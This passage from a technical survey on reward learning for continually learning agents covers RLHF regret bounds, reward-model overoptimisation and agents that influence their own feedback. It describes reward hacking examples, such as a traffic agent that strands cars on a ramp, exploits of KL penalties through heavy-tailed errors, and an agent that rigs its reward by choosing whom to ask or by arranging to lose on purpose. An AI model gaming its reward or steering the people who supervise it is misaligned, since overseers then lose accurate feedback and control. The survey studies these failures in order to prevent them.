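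The annotator model is doubtful even in games, since Knox and colleagues predicted people's choices better from regret than from summed reward. A theorem can tolerate some error of this kind. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, take labels from $M$ sources, which may be people or reward models. Each source's probability of preferring a trajectory may deviate from an ideal annotator's, as long as its deviations add up to at most $\omega$ over all $T$ episodes. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons where such deviations could do most harm, and its regret is about

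$$\sqrt{T/M} + \omega.$$

With 10,000 episodes, four sources and $\omega = 50$, this comes to 100. An algorithm that pools the same labels as if they were perfect can have regret of order $\omega\sqrt{T}$, or 5,000. Adding sources reduces the first term but not the second, and Shi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid either.

A fixed limit on the annotators' total error, $\omega$, is reasonable for a short project, but on an endless stream their errors would have to shrink over time to stay within it. If they are off by just one percentage point in every comparison, $\omega$ is $0.01\,T$ and the regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Shi and colleagues also assume that every episode starts from the same state and that each label compares the agent's trajectory with a fresh run of an approved reference policy.

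An engineer would probably first question the assumption that the agent can explore without doing harm. Exploring a lot also isn't enough. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) examine algorithms that explore optimistically, by trying whatever might turn out well. They prove that such algorithms can keep collecting comparisons that don't resolve the most important uncertainties, so that regret grows linearly over exponentially long periods. They propose asking about the differences in reward that matter most for improving the policy. Their regret bound for this scheme is sublinear, but it applies to a bandit, where a bad choice affects only one round and never damages a machine.

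### Small average error, large regret

Designers usually judge a reward model by its average error on labelled data, but this can be much smaller than its error on the states a policy visits. Suppose the model is correct except in one state that makes up 0.1% of the data, where it predicts a reward of 1 and the true reward is 0. Its average error on the data is 0.001, but for a policy that stays in that state, the error is 1 at every step.

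If ordinary behaviour earns 0.5 per step, the agent has reason to choose that policy because the policy's predicted reward is twice as high. The policy's true reward is 0, so the agent's regret grows by 0.5 per step for as long as the task runs. Making the faulty state a hundred times rarer in the data reduces the average error to 0.00001 but leaves the regret unchanged.

The general relation is easy to derive. Write $d^\pi$ for the visitation distribution of a policy and $d^D$ for that of the data. The agent picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest predicted reward, so it can prefer $\hat\pi$ to the best policy $\pi^*$ only if the model overrates one or underrates the other. Its regret per step is therefore at most

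$$\mathbb{E}_{d^{\hat\pi}}\big|\hat r - r\big| + \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi^*}}\big|\hat r - r\big|,$$

and for either policy

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}\big|\hat r - r\big| \;\le\; \max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)}\;\mathbb{E}_{d^{D}}\big|\hat r - r\big|.$$

In the example, the ratio for the agent's policy is 1,000, which turns an average error of 0.001 back into an error of 1. Low error on the data limits regret only when the ratio is small. Yang and colleagues use a finer measure for errors in value estimates, and that measure never exceeds this largest ratio.

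One remedy is to collect labels where they affect decisions. Yang and colleagues train several reward models, compute the values each one implies, and ask annotators to compare the pairs of trajectories whose relative value differs most across the models. States that no good policy would visit get few labels, even if their rewards are very uncertain. They report strong results on simulated robot-arm tasks from as few as ten comparisons, all chosen from a fixed set of recorded behaviour.

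### Coverage and how an agent outgrows it

The guarantees for offline learning, which means learning from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, depend on how well the data cover the states and actions that the best policy visits. The standard measure of coverage is the single-policy concentrability coefficient $C^*$, the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Rashidinejad and colleagues for ordinary rewards. If $C^*$ is finite, the number of samples needed for a nearly optimal policy grows in proportion to it, but if it is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that collected the data.

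The agent has to be cautious even when the data cover the best policy. In the example above, the data cover ordinary behaviour almost perfectly, with a ratio of about 1.001, and the agent still ends up in the faulty state. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) collect all the reward functions that fit the comparisons reasonably well and choose the policy whose worst result across those functions is best. If the data contain only a handful of clips of the faulty state, some of these functions will give that state a low reward, so the agent stays away. Zhan and colleagues prove that this method can match any policy that the data cover, and that it needs coverage to work.

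Comparisons between whole trajectories can require far more coverage than rewards for single steps. Suppose the target policy always takes an action that the recorded policy took half the time, and the actions don't affect which states come next. The ratio of the target policy's probability to the recorded policy's is then 2 for each state and action. For a trajectory of 20 steps it is $2^{20}$, about a million, and it doubles with each further step. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves a guarantee for comparisons that depends on the single-step ratio, which is encouraging for long clips. It also warns that when a trajectory's value is not the sum of its rewards, learning from outcomes alone may take an impractical amount of data.

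As an agent continues to learn, $d^\pi$ changes, so coverage that was good last month may be poor now. Suppose an improving agent doubles the time it spends in some state every month, from 0.1% in the first month to 51.2% in the tenth. If all the labels come from the first month, the ratio by the tenth is 512. If annotators label the same number of clips every month, the state makes up about 10% of all labels and the ratio is only about 5. Continued labelling can therefore largely replace the coverage assumption, as the Atari experiments suggested.

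It is less useful for the best policy, which may visit states the agent has never reached. A cautious agent avoids such states, so it never collects the data it would need to enter them safely.

### Choosing what to compare an agent with

Regret compares an agent's performance with a standard. Pacchiano and colleagues use the best policy as that standard, which they can define because every episode poses the same problem. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this standard makes little sense for a continually learning agent. No fixed policy stays best for such an agent, and because no situation recurs, nobody can run another policy from the same starting point or average its return over repeated trials.

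They propose judging the agent by the situations it actually reached. A deviation $\varphi$ is a systematic change to the agent's policies, such as always replacing them with one particular policy. At each time $t$, take the history $h_t$ as given and ask how much more the agent would have earned over the next $H$ steps by applying the deviation from then on. The average is the deviation regret:

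$$\rho_T(\varphi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\varphi}\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H}\gamma^{\,i-t} r_i \,\Big|\, h_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H}\gamma^{\,i-t} r_i \,\Big|\, h_t\Big]\right).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\varphi$ is the expectation with the deviation and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expectation without it. The horizon $H$ is large enough that discounting makes later rewards negligible. Bowling and Elelimy call an agent hindsight rational if this regret vanishes for every deviation in some chosen set. The definition does not require resets, recurring states or fixed dynamics.

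Bowling and Elelimy argue that one can estimate the return under a deviation, which never happened, by reweighting what did happen, provided the agent acts randomly enough to sometimes do what the deviation would have done. But these weights multiply from step to step, so the estimate could be very noisy. If the deviation always takes an action that the agent takes half the time, the weights reach about a million after 20 steps. Bowling and Elelimy concede that the measure cannot rank two agents, because each is judged on the situations it created for itself. They expect researchers to keep using ordinary returns on benchmarks for rankings.

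More troublingly, the same feature means that an agent that wrecks its machine on the first day and earns nothing from then on still counts as hindsight rational. Every deviation would also have earned nothing from the second day onwards, so the agent's deviation regret tends to zero. Nguyen and Cheng also measure regret from the states the agent reached, but they avoid this problem by having somebody reset the agent whenever it gets stuck in a bad state. Without resets, a designer would need to count irreversible losses separately.

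Deviation regret also takes the reward as given. An agent that has learned to exploit a faulty reward model could have zero deviation regret, because no alternative would have earned more of the reward it was trained on.

The table lists the main results with the assumptions that matter most on a stream.

| Result | Assumption | Does it survive on a stream? |
|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues: regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ from comparisons | Same start, fixed horizon | No |
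| | Fixed reward and environment | Rarely for long |
| | Score linear in known features | Only while the features cover what people care about |
| | Logistic annotator | Doubtful, as it is in games |
| | Free exploration | Only where mistakes do no lasting harm |
| Nguyen and Cheng: regret and resets both of order $\sqrt{T}$ | Numerical reward at every step | Only with a reliable measurement |
| | Some policy avoids resets from every start | Not if the agent can get stuck and nobody rescues it |
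| Colaço Carr and colleagues: optimal policies for endless tasks with pairwise preferences | Long-run behaviour independent of the start | Not if some damage is permanent |
| | Fixed preferences | Rarely for long |
| Saha and Gupta: dynamic regret of order $\sqrt{LkT}$ | Choices do not affect later rounds | For isolated suggestions, but not for machines |
| | Changes become rarer (for sublinear regret) | Often not |
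| Tsuchiya and colleagues: regret of order $T^{2/3}$ with changing preferences | Same start, fixed horizon | No |
| | The agent does not influence preferences | Not for recommendation systems |
| Shi and colleagues: regret of order $\sqrt{T/M} + \omega$ | Same start, fixed horizon | No |
| | Annotators' total deviation stays small | Not if they have a constant bias |
| Zhan and colleagues: nearly match any policy that the data cover | Data cover the target policy | Temporarily, and longer with fresh labels |
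| Bowling and Elelimy: deviation regret as a measure | No condition on the environment's dynamics | Yes |
| | The given reward is the true one | Not guaranteed |

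## Limiting how far the agent optimises a learned reward

A small average error in a reward model can greatly reduce the true reward an agent earns if the agent moves into the states where the model is wrong. Designers therefore try to limit how far the agent optimises predicted reward. Most of these limits depend on a fixed reference point, such as the agent's first policy or the end of training. But an agent that keeps learning indefinitely has no end of training, and its first policy becomes outdated.

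### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe to optimise however the agent searches. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for a policy's expected return under two reward functions. The pair is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

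In other words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises one return and lowers the other. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean any of three rooms, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans each room or doesn't. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are instead worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that ignores these differences and gives 1 for each room is still unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it wrongly ranks cleaning the other two rooms above cleaning the kitchen alone.

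Even the safe proxies fail once the robot can act at random. For example, one of them rewards only cleaning the attic and the bedroom. A robot that always cleans the attic and kitchen earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 2. A robot that cleans the attic and the bedroom with probability 0.6 each, and never the kitchen, earns 1.2 on both. The second robot therefore scores higher on the proxy despite earning less true reward.

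Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any finite environment where the agent may use any policy, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is trivial, meaning that it rates all policies equally. Expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. The agent can shift these frequencies slightly in any direction the environment allows, so unless both returns rise in exactly the same directions, some shift raises one and lowers the other. Restricting the agent to policies that score well on the proxy doesn't help, because it can still make small shifts among them.

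When the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, by contrast, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. A building's owner could let an agent choose among ten approved heating programmes, but the agent could not then devise new ones.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict, because it counts any disagreement, however small, and any policy, however unlikely. A dishwashing robot's proxy is hackable if it ranks washing dishes above solving climate change, but no robot is likely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Hackability means that harm is possible, but only experiments can show how much optimisation is needed to cause it.

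### Abrupt failures in more capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the first broad set of such experiments. They wrote nine faulty proxies for simulations of highway traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid, then trained agents of different sizes on each and measured the true reward. In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped abruptly at some network size, which the researchers call a phase transition.

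In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a highway. The true goal was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged their cars, which briefly slowed the traffic. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but left some passengers stuck on the ramp. A designer who saw only the smaller networks' results would have had no warning of this. In most of the tasks, the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, so a strong correlation does little to protect against this kind of failure.

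Training time matters more than network size for an agent that never stops. In a version of Riverraid where the proxy reward gave too little weight to smooth movement, larger networks did no harm. With longer training, the true and proxy rewards both rose at first, but then the true reward fell while the proxy kept rising. Giving the traffic agent finer control over acceleration also lowered its true reward, while its proxy reward hardly changed. Upgrading a machine could therefore make a tolerable proxy harmful even if the reward stays the same.

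### A curve that rises and falls

Later that year, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators and treated its scores as the true reward. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels to serve as proxies.

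They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point $\pi_0$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

where $y$ is a response. The unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the policies agree and grows as the new policy favours responses that were rare under the old one. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the gain in true reward from reinforcement learning followed

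$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The gain is back to zero at about $2.7\,d^*$.

Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew in proportion to the steps. If the formula held that far, an agent whose true reward peaked after a month would lose all its gains within another seven or eight weeks. More comparisons and larger reward models gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly did better than chance.

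Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with half the true reward's variance. Then two thirds of any predicted gain is real, so the true reward grows more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the training data. For instance, longer answers may be better only up to a point, but the reward model keeps scoring them higher beyond it.

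Their 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same divergence as the 1.2-billion-parameter one, which seems to conflict with the traffic results. But they tested only two sizes and compared them at equal distances from the start, whereas Pan and colleagues' larger networks found strategies that the smaller ones never used. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same rise and fall in methods that train no separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements as the true reward. The same formula fits these results, but a quadratic in $d$ fits about as well, so the evidence for a rise and fall is better than the evidence for this exact curve.

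### How much movement the labels support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat responses as having independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$ nats, they prove that the expected gain is at most

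$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of responses relevant to a given request. There are two separate limits here. A policy that stays within $K$ nats of its start can select only so strongly for good responses. And $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, so the agent can do no better than the best relevant one among them.

If every response is relevant, 6,800 comparisons support about 9.5 nats and a gain of at most $4.4\,\sigma$. Ten times as many comparisons support 11.8 nats and a gain of at most $4.9\,\sigma$. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of annotators and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the results.

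This is discouraging for an agent that has to stay near one starting policy, because doubling the labels adds only 0.69 nats to the budget. If labels arrive at a steady rate, the first year's total doubles by the end of year two, again by the end of year four, and again by the end of year eight. However, the proof assumes that the true reward is fixed and that the pairs are chosen without knowledge of it. A designer who keeps labelling the agent's latest behaviour violates the second assumption, which probably helps the agent.

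### Staying near a reference policy

The usual way to limit divergence is to subtract a penalty from the reward. For a request $x$ and a response $y$, the agent then trains on

$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. On average the second term is $\lambda$ times the KL divergence. For a single choice, the best policy is

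$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty made the true reward level off sooner but didn't improve it at any given divergence. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

The formula also shows what happens when a fixed reference policy goes out of date. Suppose a delivery van's reference policy dates from when one road was nearly always closed, so it takes that road once in 10,000 trips. The road then reopens and becomes the better route by 0.5 units of reward. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the agent takes it on only 1.5% of trips. The difference in reward would have to reach 0.92 for the agent to take the road half the time. If the reference policy never took the road, the agent would never take it either, however large the reward.

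A designer could instead replace the reference with the agent's current policy at regular intervals. Each replacement multiplies in another factor, so after $k$ of them

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\hat r_i(x,y)\right).$$

If the reward model stays the same, the policy after $k$ replacements of the reference is the one that a fixed reference would give with a penalty of $\lambda/k$. After 100 replacements, a strong penalty of $\lambda = 10$ has the same effect as a penalty of 0.1 with a fixed reference. PPO, the algorithm Gao and colleagues used, has an implicit penalty of this kind, which keeps each update close to a recent policy. They note that this slows the policy's movement away from its starting point, but it doesn't limit how far the policy can eventually move. If the distances $d$ add up, as they assume, 100 updates of 0.01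 nats each move the agent 100 nats away.

The sum also suggests when a moving reference is reasonable. If the designer retrains the reward model before each replacement and its errors are independent between versions, true differences in reward grow in proportion to $k$, while the errors grow only in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$. But an error that every version shares also grows in proportion to $k$, so a safer rule would be to move the reference only after someone has checked the current policy by other means.

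### Rare but enormous errors

In 2024, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso argued that a KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed errors, in which extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose that under the reference policy, the reward model overrates an action by more than $x$ with probability $1/x^2$. An agent could copy the reference policy 99% of the time and pick actions overrated by at least 10,000 the other 1%. Its divergence from the reference would be only 0.13 nats, but its predicted reward would rise by at least 100. If it instead picked actions overrated by at least a million 0.1% of the time, the divergence would fall to 0.02 nats and the gain would rise to at least 1,000.

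The agent can continue in this way without limit, so no fixed penalty strength prevents it. With normally distributed errors, a divergence of 0.02 nats could raise the predicted reward by at most 0.2 standard deviations. With heavy-tailed errors, by contrast, making an error ten times larger takes little extra divergence, because such errors were not much rarer to begin with.

For a chatbot, this mostly wastes training, since nearly all its answers are no better or worse than the reference's. For a machine that acts once a second, 0.1% of actions is 86 a day, and a single one might do permanent damage. Limiting the reward model's output to a fixed range removes this particular loophole, because no error can then exceed the range. The tail of the errors is hard to measure beforehand, since the worst errors hardly ever appear in the data.

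### Penalising where the agent goes

A small change in an agent's actions can greatly change where it spends its time. Suppose a warehouse robot needs 1,000 steps on average to leave a cluttered aisle. Its reference policy enters the aisle once in 100,000 steps and so spends 1% of its time there. A new policy that enters once in 100 steps, but otherwise behaves the same, spends 91% of its time there. The divergence between the two policies' actions, averaged over all steps, is only 0.005 nats.

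Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that KL penalties on actions have worked in language models that started from a good reference policy, and that Laidlaw and colleagues found in 2024 that other measures of divergence can work better in sequential tasks. One option is to penalise changes in the visitation distribution. Let $d^\pi$ and $d^{\text{ref}}$ be the visitation distributions of the agent and the reference, and measure their difference by

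$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\left(d^\pi(s,a) - d^{\text{ref}}(s,a)\right)^2}{d^{\text{ref}}(s,a)}.$$

Suppose that under the reference policy, the predicted and true rewards have a positive correlation $\rho$, and measure gains in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. Splitting the predicted reward into a part that follows the true reward and an uncorrelated error gives

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{predicted gain} - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\right).$$

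With $\rho = 0.8$ and a predicted gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5 if $\chi^2 = 1$. If $\chi^2 = 4$, the lower bound is −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the reference. For the robot in the aisle, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is at least 9, so its predicted gain would have to exceed 5.4 to guarantee any improvement.

In some changing environments, penalising only changes in the states visited would also work better than penalising changes in actions. As the joint of Behdin and colleagues' pendulum rusts, a controller has to push harder to keep the pendulum in the same positions. A KL penalty on actions would discourage the harder pushes, while a penalty on states would allow them.

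It is hard to know which states the reference policy would visit now. A designer with a simulator can run the policy again, but one with a single stream of experience has only old records, so the agent may be penalised because winter has come or customers have moved. If the reward depends on the whole history, exact states never recur, and the designer must compare summaries that may omit something important.

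### Stopping before the proxy misleads

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Aouad and colleagues, 2026) reviews several proposals for limiting optimisation, including 2023 work by Karwowski and colleagues. According to the paper, this work explains reward hacking geometrically. The visitation distributions that an agent can achieve form a many-sided solid. Optimisation at first raises both the learned reward and the true reward, then moves the agent to a face of the solid where the two disagree.

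This picture suggests a stopping rule. Treat each reward function as a direction in the space of visitation distributions, and suppose the designer knows that the true direction is within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy's. If the agent's next move makes an angle $\varphi$ with the proxy's direction, its angle with the true direction is at most $\varphi + \theta$. The true reward must therefore rise as long as

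$$\varphi + \theta < 90^\circ.$$

A household robot divides its time equally between cleaning the kitchen, cleaning the bedroom and standing idle. The proxy reward is 1 for the kitchen, 0.8 for the bedroom and 0 for idleness, while the true values are 0.8, 1 and 0. If the robot follows the steepest increase in proxy reward, it first cuts its idle time to zero, which leaves 56% of its time for the kitchen and 44% for the bedroom. The true reward rises from 0.60 to 0.89. After that, the robot can raise its proxy reward only by moving time from the bedroom to the kitchen, a change at 79° to the proxy's direction. If the designer trusts only that the true reward's direction is within 30° of the proxy's, the robot should stop here. If it continues until it cleans only the kitchen, the true reward falls to 0.80.

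The drawback of the guarantee is that the robot stops even when the proxy is exactly right. The designer also has to know $\theta$, which depends on errors in places the agent hasn't yet visited.

An agent that must keep learning cannot simply obey this rule. It could stop optimising one version of the reward model and resume when new labels justify a smaller $\theta$, but a frozen policy gets worse if the world changes, as with the rusting pendulum. The agent would have to keep adapting its actions to maintain its present behaviour without seeking more predicted reward.

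### Several reward models and caution

Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust high scores on which they disagree. Suppose three models rate ordinary behaviour at 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 and an exploit at 0.2, 4.8 and 5.0. The average favours the exploit, 3.3 to 3.0. The pessimistic estimate

$$\hat r_{\text{low}}(x,y) = \min_i \hat r_i(x,y)$$

favours ordinary behaviour, 2.9 to 0.2. If all three models overrate the exploit, neither method helps. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

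In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) built ensembles from reward models trained in successive rounds. With models of 70 million parameters, averaging the ensemble's rewards did no better than using the latest model alone. With models of 160 million parameters, both averaging the rewards and taking the minimum improved considerably, and by the fourth round they came close to the best method in the study, a single model trained on all the labels.

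The true reward in that study never changed. If the goal did change, keeping the old models in the ensemble would be harmful. If last year's model scores a warm building 1 and a cheap one 0, and this year's does the reverse, the minimum is 0 for both, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. Pessimism also keeps the agent out of unfamiliar states, as in Zhan and colleagues' method.

### Retraining in rounds

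Designers can also limit how far the agent goes with each reward model and then train a new one. Gao and colleagues predicted the benefit of covering a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d + \beta\ln k).$$

This assumes that each new reward model is as good for the agent's current policy as the first was for its starting policy, and that distances add. If each round covers the same distance $\delta$, then after $k$ rounds $d = k\delta$ and the total gain is $k\,\delta\,(\alpha - \beta\ln\delta)$. With a small enough $\delta$, the true reward would keep rising indefinitely by the same amount each round. Gao and colleagues say that further research should check these assumptions.

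Wolf and colleagues did so with four rounds of retraining. They used a language model with 410 million parameters as the policy and a reward model with 7 billion as the source of true preferences. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, the larger model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model on the labels. They ran most settings eight times.

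Retraining helped a lot. After the first round, the true score became negative beyond about 200 nats. Fourth-round agents that restarted from the original policy kept positive scores at similar distances. But the gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained under every method. Keeping all the labels worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample.

Agents did worst when each round continued from the previous round's policy. They overoptimised again in the second round, and their average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Agents that used the same kind of label sample but restarted from the original policy improved every round. Gao and colleagues' formula describes an agent that continues from where it stopped, so these results are evidence against the formula's optimistic assumptions. One reason the continuing agents failed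 was that their answers had become less varied, which gave later training a narrower range of answers to learn from.

Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its result was a compromise that produced steady improvement but could not recover runs that had already gone badly wrong. The penalty in these runs applied to the distance from each round's starting point, so the reference moved with the agent.

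A continually learning agent can restore its original weights even if it can't reset its environment. But doing so would erase everything it had learned since, and its original policy might no longer be competent. Wolf and colleagues' most robust method therefore depends on the starting policy remaining competent.

### Five epochs with a drift controller

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, tried to detect overoptimisation from the shape of the reward instead of how far the policy had moved. Their reward model compares responses along three learned dimensions, such as helpfulness and factual accuracy. Training puts the three scores on the same scale before combining them, so none can dominate just because its numbers are larger.

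A controller watches each dimension's share $a_l$ of the variation in scores and compares it with the share at the start:

$$D(t) = \sum_l a_l(t)\,\ln\frac{a_l(t)}{a_l(0)}.$$

If the shares began equal, $D$ would pass the threshold of 0.2 when one dimension accounted for about 65% of the variation. The controller then reduces that dimension's weight and strengthens the KL penalty, and it relaxes both changes once $D$ falls back.

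The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for five epochs, or passes through the training prompts, with reward models of two sizes. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the agent won against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for answer length. GPT-4 Turbo also judged the comparisons.

| Epoch | 2B reward model, no controller | 2B, controller | 8B reward model, no controller | 8B, controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
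| 1 | 45.39 | 45.62 | 49.74 | 49.83 |
| 2 | 48.62 | 48.93 | 55.92 | 53.96 |
| 3 | 47.13 | 51.08 | 52.84 | 56.51 |
| 4 | 43.85 | 50.81 | 51.46 | 56.84 |
| 5 | 39.27 | 50.18 | 47.82 | 56.47 |

Without the controller, the win rate fell by 9.35 points between the second and fifth epochs with the 2B reward model and by 8.10 points with the 8B one. With the controller, the win rate stayed within a point of its peak. The experiment shows that continuing to optimise a frozen reward model can undo earlier gains even when the reward has several dimensions, and that a signal available during training can help prevent this.

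It is less clear that the controller worked for the stated reason. In the 8B run without a controller, $D$ was only 0.11 at the end of the third epoch, which is below the threshold, yet the run with a controller was already 3.67 points ahead. Drift may have briefly exceeded the threshold on individual steps. Umer and colleagues also found that a threshold of 0.05 gave a win rate of 52.44 after three epochs, slightly worse than no controller, because the controller suppressed useful changes along with harmful ones.

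Five epochs are too few to show whether the plateau would last for fifty, and the researchers do not prove that the controller stabilises. As in the PEARL experiments, the agent saw the same prompts repeatedly, and its answers did not affect which prompt came next. The result is therefore weak evidence about agents whose actions have lasting consequences.

The controller would also counteract a deliberate change of goal, such as an owner beginning to care much more about accuracy than helpfulness, because it treats the initial balance between dimensions as healthy. Umer and colleagues keep the reward model frozen partly because retraining it would make that initial balance useless as a baseline. A continually learning agent needs its reward model retrained, so its designer would have to choose a new baseline each time, and could do so safely only after checking that the agent had not already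 drifted.

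## Feedback that the agent can influence

When an agent learns its reward while it acts, its actions affect what people tell it. Their answers are evidence about the goal, but they are also part of the environment, so an agent that maximises reward has a reason to steer them. If a designer instead collects every label before training begins, the agent can exploit the resulting reward model but cannot change it.

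### Choosing whom to ask

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, put this problem in mathematical form. Their agent acts for a fixed number of steps and produces a complete history $h$. A reward-learning process $\rho$ is a rule that turns each complete history into a probability distribution over reward functions, $P(R \mid h, \rho)$. The agent chooses the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

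$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R(h).$$

In this formula, the reward function scores the history, and the history is also the evidence about which reward function is right. The agent can therefore raise $V$ either by doing well under a given reward function or by steering the evidence towards one that gives higher rewards.

In their main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the answer settles the question. Banking pays 10 and medicine pays 1. Suppose the mother would name banking with probability 0.8 and the father with probability 0.3. The expected values are

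$$\text{mother: } 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 1 = 8.2, \qquad \text{father: } 0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 1 = 3.7.$$

The child asks the mother because she is more likely to name the goal that yields more reward, whether or not her advice is better. The child would still ask her even if doing so reduced the reward by 4 points under either goal.

Armstrong and colleagues call a process riggable if the agent's policy can change the expected reward function. The child's process is riggable because the expected reward function is $0.8R_B + 0.2R_D$ if the child asks the mother and $0.3R_B + 0.7R_D$ if the child asks the father, where $R_B$ is the banker's reward and $R_D$ the doctor's. It would be unriggable if the expected reward function were the same for every policy, for example if each parent named banking with probability 0.5.

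An unriggable process can still reward an agent for doing the opposite of what was intended. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to win with the colour it gets. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it earns its reward when its opponent wins. The chance that the agent is rewarded for white's victory is 50% with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

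The stronger condition is that the process be uninfluenceable. This means that facts about the environment $\mu$ determine the right reward function, and the history only provides evidence about those facts:

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

If the parents always agree, for example, asking either one simply reveals the answer. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

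### What it costs to remove the incentive

Designers can make any reward-learning process uninfluenceable by basing the goal on what would have happened under a fixed default policy. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can put its own reward function in the envelope. If the instruction refers instead to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by changing the contents.

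The designer could define the child's goal as whatever the mother would say if asked. The child then expects a reward of 8.2 whichever parent it asks. If the designer had named the father instead, it would expect 3.7. The child can no longer increase its expected reward by choosing which parent to ask, because the designer has already chosen whose answer defines the goal.

Armstrong and colleagues tested both kinds of agent with Q-learning on a small grid. The parents, some money and a stethoscope each occupy a square, and every step reduces the reward by 0.1. The default policy is to go to the mother, so her answer defines the true reward.

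| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Reward it expects | True reward | Reward of the agent with a fixed default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
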